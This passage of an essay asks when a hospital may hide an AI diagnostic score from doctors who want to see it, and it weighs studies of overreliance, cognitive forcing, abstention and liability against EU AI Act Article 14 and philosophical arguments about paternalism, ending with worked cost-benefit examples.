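Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos report that people least liked the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the averages support this only weakly. When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, people gave the immediate displays 3.78 and the forcing designs 3.62, a difference that could be due to chance. But they rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

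The evidence for a trade-off comes from correlations and from one subgroup. People who liked and trusted their display more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking rated forcing significantly lower than immediate displays (3.44 against 3.75), yet benefited most from it. When the advice was wrong, they got the whole answer right 2% of the time with immediate displays and 11% with forcing. The other half of participants rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance, and liked the two kinds of display about equally.

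A more recent experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), also found a mismatch between what people liked and what worked. Its 214 participants received drafts written by a language model, each with the model's plan for the task. Three of the five drafts contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

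The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only against the "what if" group, not against the group with no exercise. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging a draft correctly than the group with no exercise. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, but this did not significantly reduce overreliance either. So cognitive forcing with language models has not clearly replicated the 2021 result.

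These exercises resemble "reflection machines", a proposal for software that questions a person's decision instead of recommending one. Such a program might ask the doctor which finding on the film would change her mind. It withholds nothing if the doctor also sees the score. But Ghosh and colleagues' results show that a sensible question may not improve her decision, and she has to answer it on every case.

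### Advice that is easier to check

Cognitive forcing makes people put more effort into checking advice, but designers can also make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it.

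Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI advice. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), where it saved a lot of work, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to follow, and people who got them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path.

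In a small follow-up, the AI's suggested path through the maze turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed the AI's wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance. Similarly, the veterinary radiologists were less swayed by the AI when a finding was critical.

This kind of explanation withholds nothing from the expert, but few medical explanations are so easy to check. When a pneumonia score is wrong, the film shows no error as obvious as a crossed wall. The tool could mark the patch of lung behind its score to show the doctor where to look, but she would still have to decide what the patch was. An explanation that only looks easy to check can do harm. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists seldom rejected a wrong answer when it came with a citation they thought supported it.

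*DiagLink* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a system that shows physicians the patient's history, possible diagnoses, the reasoning behind them and related medical knowledge. Over 12 test cases, physicians' trust ratings averaged 81 for correct diagnoses and 30 for wrong ones, and the developers saw no noticeable anchoring. A gap that wide is unusual, so the wrong diagnoses may have been easy to spot.

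### Describing instead of recommending

An AI can report what it has found without telling the expert what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers had deliberately biased one version of a language model, GPT-2, to recommend the police more often for black or Muslim men.

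Without AI, clinicians treated black and white men alike. Among clinicians who got the biased model's instructions, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for black men as for white men over all the calls they read. Among those who got only its flags for "risk of violence", the ratio was 1.12, which could be chance. But flags also weakened the effect of the unbiased model's advice. Its instructions multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74, and its flags by 1.57. The experiment measured bias and had no correct answers, so it can't show which wording led to better decisions overall.

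The pneumonia tool's advice is already descriptive: it gives a score and leaves the treatment to the doctor. Adam and colleagues note that risk scores resemble their descriptive flags. Scores also misled the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, so the hospital has little to gain from making the advice descriptive.

The hospital could still remove the cut-off. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw the advice immediately reported 20% of the findings the AI gave 55% to 59% confidence, and 48% of those just above 60%, where the red triangle appeared. If the triangle caused most of that jump, the hospital could show the confidence number without any mark at 50. *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems leave value judgements to people but are not neutral, because they can favour some goals over others. A cut-off does this, since its position depends on how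 many false alarms are worth one missed case.

Zhang and colleagues tested description on 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport in simulated emergencies. Eight pilots had no AI, and eight got recommendations once the emergency began. Another eight got only hints throughout the flight, such as a coloured mark for a wet runway, and the last eight got both.

In one scenario the AI's figures favoured Hanover but left out the heavy traffic there. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six with recommendations, four with hints and three with both. Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. Hints could also mislead. A red mark for a slightly wet runway put some pilots off Berlin even though they thought the runway was safe.

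Pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster in a medical emergency than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was borderline significant. Many of those with both had already planned where they would land. All the pilots accepted the hints, which one called "less patronizing", while 11 rejected the recommendations or found them unhelpful. If the system could also rank the airports, giving pilots only hints withholds advice. Giving them both withholds nothing, and pilots who had both did no worse.

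### Confidence displays and training

A system can also show the expert its confidence in its advice. In the meal experiment, one of the immediate displays showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and people who saw it did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which confidence displays improved reliance, but warn that a model can be wrong with high confidence. In that case the display makes the error more persuasive.

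Training restricts the expert least, since it doesn't change what she sees on her screen. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos cite clinical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. Training is probably not enough by itself with language models either, since the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed errors planted in a language model's advice.

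### Changing the help from case to case

A program that predicts how a person will use advice can do more than show or hide it. Buçinca and colleagues' 2024 adaptive system used the recorded decisions of 142 people prescribing exercise to learn which of four displays suited each person and question. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those using the version trained for accuracy made significantly better decisions than those given any other kind of support. People using a version trained to teach the task learned more than those using the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they did not enjoy effortful thinking.

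Adaptive help is only partly an alternative to withholding, because one of its four displays offers no assistance. A hospital could replace that display with a button that reveals the score. The software would still choose how prominent the score was, but the doctor could always see it. This would also answer part of her complaint about being singled out, since a wrong prediction about her would mean an extra click rather than losing the evidence. Nobody has shown that the system would stay as accurate with this change.

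### How the alternatives compare

| Measure | Accuracy | Time | What the expert can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay until a first opinion | About the same as immediate advice; less use of right and wrong advice | No measurable cost for radiologists | Everything, after answering |
| Button or forced wait | Better when the AI is wrong, the same overall | A click, or 30 seconds per case | Everything |
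| Questions about the AI's plan | No clear gain over no questions | The time to answer | Everything, after answering |
| Explanation that is cheap to check | Less overreliance on hard mazes | The time to check | Everything |
| Description without instruction | Less biased decisions, but weaker influence of good advice | Probably none | The findings, without a recommendation |
| Hints with recommendations | Fewer pilots overrelied than with recommendations alone, but possibly by chance | Faster in one emergency | Everything |
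| Confidence display | No gain in the meal experiment | Almost none | Everything |
| Adaptive help | Better than other kinds of support | Varies | Everything only if "no assistance" becomes a button |
| Withholding | Small gains in some tests, more missed cases in others | Saves the time of weighing the advice | Only what the software lets through |

These results come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked against one another. Only Noti and Chen's bail experiment compared delaying all the advice with hiding some of it. Hiding some of it scored slightly higher overall but led to more missed cases.

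A button that reveals the AI's score saves as much time as withholding the score for doctors who don't want it, and still lets the others see it. So the hospital has a case for withholding the score only from a doctor who would press the button and would still follow too many wrong scores after giving her own diagnosis first.

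## How much weight does an expert's wish to see the advice deserve?

A doctor who would ask for the AI's advice on every film clearly wants it, and the hospital has to decide how much weight to give her wish against its data on her errors. Some other experts want the AI to give them information without a recommendation, and a few would rather not see its output at all.

### What experts say they want

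A doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), a study of intensive care, was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and preferred to see the data and then decide. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that clinicians who treat patients in immediate danger were open to AI support during resuscitations, but wanted both clear advice and room for their own judgement. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), some clinicians resisted bringing AI into their reasoning at all, while many others found it useful and had detailed views on which kinds of information helped. The intensive-care doctor might welcome a hospital's decision to hide recommendations and keep showing the measurements.

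Clinicians agree more about who should make the final decision. In the survey behind *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), 86% used AI in their current job, but no more than about 5% supported letting AI write new prescriptions, or renew high-risk ones, without a clinician's approval. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. These answers concern control over the decision, which doctors keep even when the hospital hides an AI score from them, so the survey does not show that clinicians want to see every output.

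Researchers have asked clinicians whether they want to see AI advice far more often than they have asked judges or caseworkers. Judges in Virginia who used risk scores less over time presumably did not want one in every case.

What experts want can also change quickly. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) asked 448 software developers what limits they set on AI autonomy. Their accountability for a task predicted whether they would let AI do the work, and their identification with the task predicted whether they would let AI make decisions for them. Their limits also shifted with their experience of AI, and may shift again with the next model release. If a hospital asks its doctors whether they want to see an AI tool's advice only when it installs the tool, their answers may be out of date a year later.

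### Confident people and constant advice

The doctor's wish to see the scores may also be a poor guide to how she will use them. In the 2026 experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people who considered themselves experts used an AI more when it sometimes abstained than when it always advised.

The 455 participants, recruited online, each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Every question had four or five options, two of them good. Participants answered, read the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. For 213 of them, the AI advised every time. The other 242 read beforehand that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the eight questions they saw "No advice available". The researchers had chosen those two questions at random. On the last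 two questions everyone got advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who switched to the AI's option | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants who switched | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden reported by self-rated experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden reported by others | 2.81 | 2.81 |

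The self-rated experts were the 115 people who scored highest on a questionnaire about their own financial skill. The effect of abstention differed significantly between them and the other participants, but the fall among the others could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of reconciling advice with one's own opinion. A confident person makes that effort whenever the AI disagrees with her, and eventually stops. Occasional abstentions give her a rest. Someone who is unsure of herself finds the question itself tiring, so a missing recommendation brings her no relief. The timing fits this account. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention (61% and 57%). Afterwards the rate was 67% for those whose AI abstained and 41% for those who always got advice. Abstention seems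 to have kept acceptance from declining rather than made experts more receptive than they were at the start.

But the researchers estimate that relief from the burden raised the experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15. They also measured it after the decisions, so they can't show that the burden caused the decisions.

The experiment bears only indirectly on the hospital's problem. All of the AI's advice was sound, so nobody could over-rely on it, and we can't tell whether abstention would also make people readier to accept wrong advice. Participants did not need a professional qualification. Their belief in their own skill predicted who responded well to abstention, but their accuracy on the questions did not. Wolczynski and colleagues expect professionals to respond in the same way because professionals tend to be confident, but the experiment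 did not test any.

They also recommend nearly the reverse of the hospital's plan. They would use abstention for confident, experienced users and give constant advice to people who depend on it, whereas the hospital wants to hide scores from a doctor because she follows them too readily.

Still, this study cites fieldwork in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI results because reconciling them with their own readings was too laborious. The doctor who demands every score may want all sixty a day in January and ignore most of them by March. That is a good reason to offer her a filter that she can switch off.

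### She answers for the decision

If the doctor misses a pneumonia, she will have to explain herself, so she wants to have seen whatever the hospital's AI found. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI advice changes how much people blame a doctor, though seeing it can leave her worse off.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists on trial for missing an abnormality, in one case bleeding in a patient's brain. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 follow-up in which 282 people read about the same brain-bleed case. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, and others that she had looked both before and after.

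| What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Found against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clear is wrong | One third |
| The AI found it (2025) | Nearly 75% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist looked once (2026) | Nearly 75% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist looked before and after (2026) | 53% |

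A radiologist who was going to miss the bleed anyway would be safer in court if she had never seen the AI's flag. But the flag would also have given her another chance to find the bleed, which matters more to the patient.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found a similar pattern in the United States and Germany. Participants read about a cancer doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose that then harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American lay people rated the doctor's reasonableness 5.45 out of 7 if he accepted the advice and 4.74 if he rejected it. German physicians, whose profession supplies the court-appointed experts in such cases, gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting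 it seemed about equally reasonable. The American results match those of Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Americans also rated an unusual dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it (5.16) than when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice (4.74), so following the AI gives a doctor some protection.

This gives doctors a reason to follow a score they don't believe. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI push radiologists to agree with it, and that patients then undergo needless tests. Fear of a lawsuit can cause overreliance, and a hospital could cite that as a reason to hide doubtful scores.

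None of these experiments included a hidden score. Jurors who learned that the hospital's software had flagged the bleed but hidden the flag from the doctor might blame the hospital, the doctor or both. Participants also read short summaries and heard no lawyers, and AJMC (2026) notes that such a study can't predict real verdicts.

The doctor's responsibility means she should not be blamed for a score the hospital kept from her, but it does not prove that she must see every score. The 2026 result also gives her a selfish reason to accept a delay, since jurors were much more lenient toward a radiologist who had formed her own opinion first.

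### She knows things the tool does not

The pneumonia tool analyses only the X-ray, while the doctor may know that the patient had lung surgery last year and that the shadow is a scar. Her knowledge is an excellent reason for her to make the diagnosis, but it is a reason to show her the score only if she combines it with the score well. Child-protection teams in Colorado seem to have combined the two well, but Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists, who read the same X-rays as their AI, on average did not. A ward doctor who has examined the patient may therefore have a better claim to the score than a radiologist who has only the X-ray.

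A reliance model handles private knowledge badly because its inputs include the doctor's diagnosis and confidence but not her reasons. When she dismisses a shadow because of the surgery, hiding a high score does no harm, since she would rightly have ignored it. Hiding it does harm when she leans against pneumonia but a high score, together with a fever that only she knows about, would have changed her mind.

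If the practice cases include the patients' notes, the hospital can have the developers count how often the clinician was right when she overruled the tool and how often she was right when she deferred to it. A good record supports her request to see the scores, but with a poor one she can't base that request on what she knows about her patients.

### She needs to learn where the tool fails

A doctor who never sees the tool's mistakes can't learn to recognise them, but seeing them may not teach her much either. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people who receive a recommendation with an explanation do not seem to learn the task from it. Learning the tool's weaknesses is different from learning the task, and requires knowing which scores were wrong. Doctors often never hear how a diagnosis turned out, and in those cases a wrong score they accepted looks just like a right one. The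 20 clinicians whom Wang and colleagues interviewed all denied that the AI had misled them, though the readings contained 132 cases in which it apparently had.

A monthly review would teach the doctor more than live scores would. The hospital could show her thirty old cases, each with her diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the AI's score, including scores it had hidden at the time. Her need to learn is therefore a strong reason to show her the scores afterwards, but a weak reason to show them while the patient is waiting. If the hospital never finds time for the reviews, she can learn only from live scores, and she has a stronger claim to see them.

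### She resents the distrust

If hiding a score insults the doctor, as Cornell's account of paternalism suggests, her objection does not depend on whether the policy works. Some people care about a policy's method as well as its result. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked students in Germany, Israel and the United States to compare ways a government might encourage healthy eating. Between 55% and 67%, depending on the country, strictly preferred labels on healthy food to background music that would steer diners towards it, even if the music worked better. Between 21% and 37% preferred an app with nutritional information to menus that listed the healthiest dishes first. Worries about manipulation, and that stricter measures would follow, seemed to explain most of the opposition.

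Israeli and American students minded steering less when an employer did it, which is somewhat reassuring for a hospital, but German students minded it just as much. The students were giving up only an imaginary benefit to diners like themselves, whereas the doctor would be giving up her patients' health, which she has no right to do. The same applies, less strongly, to users who give lower ratings to a forcing design that improves their decisions.

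The hospital's explanation may affect how much the doctor resents the policy. Participants in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, which criticizes no one. To describe a reliance model honestly, the hospital would have to tell the doctor that the software predicts she will misuse the score. The hospital can't learn from the experiment how she would react to that, and using the kinder wording would deceive her.

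Resentment may also undermine the policy. Doctors who already use AI every day can describe a difficult case to a general-purpose chatbot, and they have a motive to do so if they know the hospital is hiding its own AI's scores. They would then be relying on a tool the hospital has never tested instead of one whose error rate it knows.

### Autonomy for the patient's sake

One argument against deferring to a doctor's wish to see the advice is that her discretion exists for the patient's benefit. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen, contrasts this discretion with the patient's freedom to refuse treatment even for a foolish reason, because it is his life. It calls the doctor's freedom to decide "a purposeful autonomy", which she has because no general rule fits every patient and somebody must adapt treatment to each one. The essay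 allows the hospital to narrow her discretion if another arrangement serves patients better, and suggests that the hospital may even have to.

The essay sets aside a doctor's personal autonomy, which lets her refuse to perform an abortion on grounds of conscience. Wanting to see a pneumonia score is hardly a matter of conscience. The essay also argues that if AI support has been shown to improve decisions for patients, a doctor has no right to ignore it, although she may reject a particular recommendation for good reasons. By the same reasoning, she has no right to insist on AI support that makes her decisions worse.

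Yet the essay concludes that doctors still need discretion, because today's tools are limited. It lists three conditions for exercising it: enough information about the AI and its output, enough skill to fit that output into a clinical decision, and freedom to depart from that output. Hiding the score removes some of the information. But a doctor who regularly abandons correct diagnoses when the score is wrong lacks some of the skill, so showing her everything would not give her the autonomy the essay defends.

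Doctors already work within many limits. A hospital decides which scanners to buy and which drugs its pharmacy stocks, and many hospitals require a specialist's approval before a doctor may prescribe certain antibiotics. Few people think such rules wrong doctors. But these rules usually apply to the whole staff, and a doctor who disagrees can call the specialist and argue, whereas a program that hides scores from one doctor gives her nobody to argue with.

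The comparison with scanners and drugs may also weaken as AI becomes routine. *Beyond Automation* proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated AI tool is so established, accessible and well integrated into care that professionals can reasonably be expected to consider it. A hospital that hid the tool's scores after that point would stop the doctor from meeting her profession's standard.

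A judge's independence also protects defendants from anyone who would pressure the court, but only if officials do not make exceptions whenever they think they know better. Evidence that filtering AI advice would improve decisions is therefore a weaker reason to do it for judges than for doctors. Caseworkers have a weaker claim than judges to see the advice, because their agency delegates their discretion to them and can narrow it by a general rule, as Allegheny County does for its investigators.

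### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act says what the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to do. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults,
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output,
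- interpret the output correctly,
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it.

The list does not require overseers to see every output. A tool that openly abstains in the range where it is unreliable could satisfy all five points, and the notice might help the doctor understand the tool's limits. Hiding scores without telling her fits the list badly, because she can't monitor or override scores she doesn't know about. Hiding a score also changes some diagnoses, which undercuts a possible reply from the hospital that there is nothing to override. If the program that hides scores is part of the system, her power not to use the system in a particular situation arguably includes switching that program off for one patient. She could then, in effect, reveal the hidden score by pressing a button.

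A hospital could get around this reading by assigning oversight to a safety officer who sees every score. The article protects the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", so the doctor could then claim nothing under it. The article also calls only for overseers to be aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, rather than requiring that the result be hidden. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, objects that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias.

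Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes law enforcement and credit assessment and the second includes medical devices, so the pneumonia tool probably has until August 2028. Models of a system already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Adding a program that hides scores might be such a change.

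### Which wishes count for themselves

Some of the doctor's wishes would deserve respect even if granting them made no difference to any patient. She wants to know that the hospital hides scores and what rule it follows, to see its record of her reliance on them, and not to be blamed for advice she never saw. These wishes concern how the hospital treats someone who works for it, and granting them does patients almost no harm. Telling her each time a score is hidden may be an exception, because the notice can reveal the score, so she may have to settle for knowing the general rule.

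A doctor's wish to see an AI tool's score for her current patient is different from a wish that affects only her, because the patient may be harmed. Her claims that she will use the score well, that she knows things the tool does not, or that she will learn from its mistakes are predictions that the hospital can check against her record. Her opinion is still evidence, since a doctor who has used the tool for two years may have noticed that it misreads films from the portable scanner before any study has found this. If colleagues with good records say the same, the hospital should suspect the model before it doubts the doctors.

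A wish not to see the score deserves the same treatment. A doctor may be right that scores distract her, but if they would have flagged many of the cases she missed, not seeing them harms her patients.

Hiding the scores from an expert who wants to see them still insults her after all the predictions have been checked. The insult matters in itself, though much less than a missed pneumonia, and it matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the hospital's figures don't show whether patients do better with the scores shown or hidden, the harm principle gives the hospital no reason to refuse her, and she should be allowed to see the scores.

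## How strong must the evidence be before an expert's wish is overridden?

If the evidence for and against hiding the scores is evenly balanced, the doctor who wants to see them should be allowed to. In practice, the evidence usually favours one side. A hospital that wants to refuse her needs to know first who is responsible for producing the evidence, and then how strongly it must favour hiding the scores.

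### Who has to prove what

In his early essay on paternalism, Dworkin places a heavy burden of proof on authorities that restrict people for their own good. They must show exactly what harm they expect and how likely it is, with evidence that meets a high standard. He adapts a maxim about criminal trials to say that it is better for ten people to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. Unlike the maker of a new drug, who must produce evidence that it has been tested, a person doesn't have to prove in advance that his private habits are harmless.

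The doctor can claim this presumption as a competent adult. The hospital can reply that Dworkin's maxim concerns people who ruin themselves. If she follows a wrong score, she harms a patient who never agreed to the risk. The score is also more like the new drug than the private habit, since it changes the treatment of people who didn't choose it. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI advice made radiologists no more accurate on average, so showing the score requires evidence too. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, thinks very strong evidence might justify mandates and bans even where people endanger only themselves.

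Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. When the hospital installs the tool, it has to show that patients do at least as well when doctors see the scores as when they don't. The doctor's wish to see the scores is no substitute for that proof, and without it she has no more claim to them than to an untested drug. Once the hospital has the proof and shows the scores to the whole department, it has to justify hiding them from her, because that is an exception to a policy it has already defended. The hospital can also gather the evidence more easily, since it has the logs, the later diagnoses and the statisticians, while she would have to prove her reliability in her own time.

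In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) argues that a policeman who sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand may stop him by force, because hardly anyone would choose to do that. But Feinberg thinks the state would show little respect for Doe's autonomy if it demanded proof from him that he was calm and competent. The presumption against him only means that somebody has to find out whether he is. Similarly, the general finding that many doctors follow wrong scores entitles the hospital to examine the doctor's record, and perhaps to hold back some scores while it does so, but not to hide them until she proves that she doesn't make this mistake.

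### Rules for how much is enough

The economist Colin Camerer and four colleagues proposed a cost-benefit rule in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), an article that tries to win over readers who distrust paternalism. They call a regulation asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly benefits people who make errors and costs fully rational people little or nothing. Let *p* be the share of people who make the error, *B* the benefit to each of them, *C* the cost to each of the others, *I* the cost of implementing the policy and ΔΠ the change in firms' profits, with the last two also counted per person. The regulation is worth having when

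(*p* × *B*) − [(1 − *p*) × *C*] − *I* + ΔΠ > 0.

Suppose three doctors in ten follow wrong scores too often. Hiding scores from the whole department prevents 20 units of harm a year to the patients of each such doctor, but causes 10 units to the patients of each other doctor. The average net benefit per doctor is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1, so the policy does more harm than good even before counting the cost of running it. Hiding each score until the doctor presses a button might prevent only 12 units of harm to the first group's patients, but cause only 1 unit to the second group's. The net benefit is then 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.9. The button is better overall, even though it helps the first group less, because it does so little harm to the second group's patients.

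A reliance model could do better than either by hiding scores only from the three, which would bring *C* down to zero. But it has to identify those three correctly, and *C* rises with each doctor it wrongly selects.

The formula adds profits to welfare, so a policy that reduced paid reading time could pass even if patients did slightly worse. A hospital that uses the formula should report the money separately. The formula also treats *p*, *B* and *C* as known, but the dispute with the doctor is mostly about how well anyone knows them.

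Feinberg's sliding scale requires a choice to be more voluntary as the harm the chooser risks grows worse or more permanent. Feinberg would let a man who mistakes cherry jam for strawberry put it on his toast, perhaps with a friendly word. If the man is pouring arsenic on his eggs, Feinberg would stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. A 50% chance of serious injury calls for a stricter test of voluntariness than a 20% chance. Feinberg suggests that the standards of evidence should perhaps also be stricter when the risks are high and the harm is grave or irrevocable.

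The scale measures how voluntary a person's choice about herself is, so it doesn't fit a doctor whose choice is fully voluntary and whose patient bears the risk. But the principle behind it, that people should take more care over mistakes that can't be undone, still applies and can count against either showing or hiding a score. Showing a score that leads to a needless course of antibiotics usually does temporary harm. Hiding a score that would have revealed a pneumonia may lead to a death, so a hospital that risks this needs better evidence than one that risks only extra prescriptions.

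Feinberg also asks when an expert may act on a view that other experts reject. If a layman insists that a drug is harmless and his doctor disagrees, we may presume the layman is wrong. But Feinberg's Dr. Roe is a distinguished biochemist whose own experiments contradict a government laboratory's cautious opinion. As long as nobody knows for sure who is right, Feinberg thinks Roe has the right to act on his own view, even if it turns out to be mistaken. That right ends where the facts are certain, so even Roe has no right to eat food that others know is poisoned, unless he is choosing suicide.

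A doctor who disputes a reliance model's forecast is in some ways like Roe, because the forecast is an opinion about her and may be wrong. But Roe would take his drug himself, whereas she would be treating someone else based on her opinion, so she can't claim his right. She can insist that the hospital check her disagreement instead of treating it as a layman's ignorance, though the check may show that she is wrong. Sunstein, reviewing Conly's book in The New York Review of Books, argued against Mill that outsiders may know the probabilities much better than the person who is choosing, and a hospital that has logged how often she switched to wrong scores is one of those outsiders.

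Conly sets four conditions for a coercive measure. It must prevent an activity that conflicts with people's own long-term ends, it must work, its benefits must exceed its material and psychological costs, and no other measure may have a better margin of benefit over cost. She also insists that a measure both stop the targeted activity and achieve its larger purpose. A city that banned cupcakes to reduce obesity would fail the second test if people ate layer cake instead. A hospital that hid its pneumonia scores would be in the same position if its doctors described their films to a chatbot, or if needless treatments fell while missed illnesses did not, as happened in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

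Conly's model case is New York City's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants, which began in 2008. The city first ran a year-long education campaign, but among restaurants whose practice officials could determine, the share using trans fats in oils or spreads stayed at half. Under the ban, the share fell below 2%, and restaurants did not switch to other harmful fats. When Conly wrote, it was still unclear whether New Yorkers' hearts had benefited, though coronary heart disease seemed to have declined in Denmark, which had banned trans fats several years earlier. Diners gave up almost nothing, since taste and prices stayed the same. In Camerer and colleagues' terms, *C* was close to zero, which makes this an easy case. The doctor's case is harder because she wants what the hospital would take away.

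Dworkin held that if society can reach its goal without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. Conly replies that milder measures impose burdens too, and that people may sometimes prefer a rule to constant hectoring. A doctor might well find sixty forced waits a day more irritating than a few hidden scores. Pope, in *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, asks for more than Conly does, because the first of his seven conditions is strong evidence that the others hold. A hospital would have to compare milder measures under either Dworkin's view or Conly's, since Dworkin would have it find out whether any of them works, and Conly would have it find out which works best for the burden it imposes.

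### A thousand hidden scores

An invented example shows what such a comparison has to measure. Software has hidden the tool's score from doctors in 1,000 cases, and the hospital has worked out what would have happened if they had seen it. In 900 cases, nothing would have changed. In the other 100, the scores would have caused some errors and prevented others.

| If the doctors had seen the scores | False alarms | Missed cases | All errors |
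|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the scores would have caused | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Errors the scores would have prevented | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Hiding the scores therefore reduced the total number of errors by 20. But if a missed case does three times as much harm as a false alarm, the policy made patients worse off by 20 units of harm. The errors it avoided (50 false alarms and 10 missed cases) come to 50 + 10 × 3 = 80 units, and the errors it allowed (10 false alarms and 30 missed cases) come to 10 + 30 × 3 = 100.

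If a missed case counts *m* times as much as a false alarm, hiding the AI's advice avoids 50 + 10*m* units of harm and causes 10 + 30*m*, so its net benefit is 40 − 20*m*.

| Weight of a missed case | Harm avoided by hiding | Harm caused by hiding | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| 5 | 100 | 160 | −60 |

Hiding breaks even at a weight of 2, the ratio in the pneumonia example of the first section. At that ratio the doctor would get her scores, because hiding them would have no net benefit. With the same counts, a bail court that thought a needless night in jail three times as bad as a missed court date would hide the scores, because hiding would avoid 50 × 3 + 10 = 160 units of harm and cause 10 × 3 + 30 = 60. An institution should therefore fix its weights before it sees any results, so that it can't pick the weight that suits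 the policy it already prefers.

The answer also depends on how well the software chooses which scores to hide. With the weight still at 3, an improved rule might show some of the 30 scores that would have prevented a missed case. If it shows 7 of them, hiding causes 10 + 23 × 3 = 79 units of harm and is barely the better choice. If it shows 15, hiding causes 55 and is clearly better. A slightly worse rule that hid five more of these scores would raise the harm from 100 to 115, weakening the case for hiding.

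Chance also matters, because only 100 of the 1,000 cases are informative. If all errors count equally, the saving of 20 errors has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 40. If missed cases are weighted at 3, the interval runs from 60 units worse to 20 units better, so the hospital could not tell whether hiding the advice had helped or harmed. If the same rates continued, it would need at least 4,000 cases with the advice hidden to be reasonably sure.

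A department can collect that many cases quickly. If 30 doctors each read 60 films a day and the software hides one score in ten, 4,000 cases take about a month, plus the wait for final diagnoses. A single doctor would need about three years, and by then the tool and her habits would have changed. A hospital can therefore gather good evidence for a rule that covers everyone, but it will rarely have equally good evidence about one doctor.

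### Better tools raise the cost of hiding

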